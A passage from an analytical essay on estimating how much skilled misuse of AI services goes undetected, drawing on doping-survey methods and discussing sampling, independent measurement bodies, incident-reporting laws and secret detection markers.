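The remedy is to decide in advance which results would count as evidence that skilled misuse is rare. One would be a marker that does not rise in a large enough sample. Suppose trials show that 40% of skilled intruders with AI take data within an hour, compared with 2% of intruders before AI. If analysts then examine 1,000 intrusions by groups that hide well and find 22 that took data within an hour, AI use of the kind in the trials probably accounts for no more than about 3.5% of the intrusions. A sample of 50 would be far too small, because even if 10% of those intruders used AI, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no more than one intrusion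 that fast. Similarly, the blood-doping estimate for country H in 2013 was 0%, but its upper limit was 14% because the sample included only 18 endurance athletes.

A retest that finds no skilled misusers would also be useful evidence, provided the detector can catch skilled testers. Suppose a provider with a million accounts has stored a random sample of 50,000, and reviewers find no skilled misusers among them. If the detector caught half of the operations that skilled testers had planted, the service probably has no more than about 120 skilled misusers.

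The third result would be a high detection rate in planted tests of the provider's everyday monitoring. If the provider caught 45 of 50 operations run by skilled testers, finding two skilled actors in the record would suggest that fewer than ten exist, assuming real misusers hide about as well as the testers.

Together, these results would be strong evidence that skilled misuse of that service is rare. Someone could still argue that more skilled actors are using private models, working slowly and leaving nothing behind. That might be true, but they should then name some other trace these actors would leave. Otherwise, they have no basis for estimating how many such actors there are.

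People who doubt that much misuse is hidden should likewise state beforehand how large a marker excess, or how many confirmed cases in a retest, would change their minds.

### Who should do the measuring

Providers hold the best data and have mixed reasons for publishing it. A report about a foreign spy ring shows that a company is vigilant, while a report about a fraud that ran unnoticed for a year might bring lawsuits. Even an honest company has to choose which results to release. Anthropic reported that among the accounts it banned, AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% over the year while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell how much of this reflects what attackers did and how much reflects what the company was looking for. Guru and colleagues shared some of these results with Verizon, a telecoms company, for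 its 2026 report on data breaches, but this did not give Verizon's readers a way to check them.

Outside bodies often have to rely on what AI companies and the press publish. For example, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, draws on news articles about a campaign that Anthropic had disclosed.

The 2011 doping survey shows that an organisation with a stake in the result can delay publication if it controls access to the participants. WADA commissioned the study and had the researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement in October 2011, after they had presented their results. According to the University of Tübingen's *World Anti-Doping Agency basically agrees to publication of Tübingen study on doping* (2016), the researchers did not know that WADA had promised to consult the athletics federation,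 then called the IAAF, before agreeing to publication. A lawyer for WADA spent two years asking for the federation's consent and reported no reply. The university employed the lead author and was a party to the dispute, but WADA confirmed the central point. A WADA spokesman quoted in the BBC's *IAAF accused of suppressing athletes' doping study* said the federation had let the researchers approach athletes on condition that it approved any publication.

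AP's *IAAF denies claims it blocked publication of doping study* reports that the federation denied having vetoed the paper and said it had "serious reservations" about the researchers' interpretation of the results. IAAF (2015) described the survey as a trial of possible new methods. The later argument over the two surveys suggests that the reservations had some basis, but other researchers could have started that argument years earlier if they had been able to read the paper.

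Sport has since made testers more independent of event organisers. The International Testing Agency began work in 2018 and now runs testing and retesting for the IOC and many federations, although the organisations that hire it still pay for its work. Research has been slower to become independent. In their 2026 review, Petróczi and colleagues found no case of a wholly separate team re-analysing another team's survey data.

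A measurement body for AI could choose the random sample of accounts, send every provider the same frozen detector and publish the totals whether or not the providers liked them. It should be separate from the police and intelligence services, so that customers have less reason to opt out or move to private models.

### What reporting laws add

The incident-reporting laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 were not designed to measure hidden misuse. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than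 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Most fraud and espionage would fall well short of that. The reports are confidential, but the office must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under both laws, companies can report only incidents that they or others have noticed. The laws will make the record of detected misuse more complete for the worst cases, and the number of reports may jump because reporting is now compulsory.

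Neither law gives outside researchers a right to examine customers' conversations. The Commission can demand information from a provider to check that it is obeying the AI Act, but this power doesn't amount to regular access for measurement. A provider can also let outside assessors in under a contract that determines what they can see and publish. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent because it lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms.

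Providers also share information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Sharing should help providers catch more misusers, but it makes the overlap between their lists less useful for estimating how many they all miss. Each provider could keep the overlap useful by recording, for every case, whether it had found the misuse before anyone warned it.

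### Why a group estimate can't identify a misuser

A group estimate can be accurate without showing which members of the group are guilty. In the model that estimated a 21.2% doping rate at Daegu, an athlete who gave the most incriminating answer, four true statements, had only a 52% chance of having doped. Faiss and colleagues estimated that 89% of country Q's 19 endurance athletes at Daegu were blood doping. Even if that figure were exactly right, two of the 19 would be clean, and the estimate wouldn't show which two. Petróczi and colleagues say that survey estimates can't support accusations against individuals or be used directly as a basis for enforcement.

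In the invented case, 56 of the 400 timed intrusions were fast, and about 8 would have been fast without AI. An investigator who blamed AI for every fast intrusion would be wrong in about one case in seven. A provider that closed all its accounts in some region after learning that 10% were involved in fraud would do far worse, since it would punish nine innocent customers for every fraudster.

A provider could reasonably use the same estimate to decide where to look more closely, as long as it required separate evidence before acting against anyone. It would then have to exclude the results of those targeted checks from its next estimate. Otherwise, misuse in that region would appear to rise simply because the provider was searching there more closely.

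### Publishing a marker without ruining it

Publishing a marker lets other researchers check estimates based on it, but misusers can then learn to avoid it. This risk is smallest for markers that are hard to hide, such as simultaneous break-ins. If criminals attacked fewer companies to avoid standing out, that would itself be a good outcome.

A measurement body could publish some of its markers of AI use and keep a random selection of the others secret. Suppose that in the first year, the estimate from each set is that 12% of intrusions used AI. A year after publication, the estimate from the published set has fallen to 6%, while the estimate from the secret set is still 12%. Attackers have probably learned to hide the published markers. If both estimates had fallen to 6%, a real decline would be more likely, though newer models might instead have stopped leaving the markers in both sets.

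The body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret marker at the start. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the marker, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the marker. When a marker stopped being useful, the body could release it with the old data. Other researchers could then confirm that it was the original and repeat the calculation.
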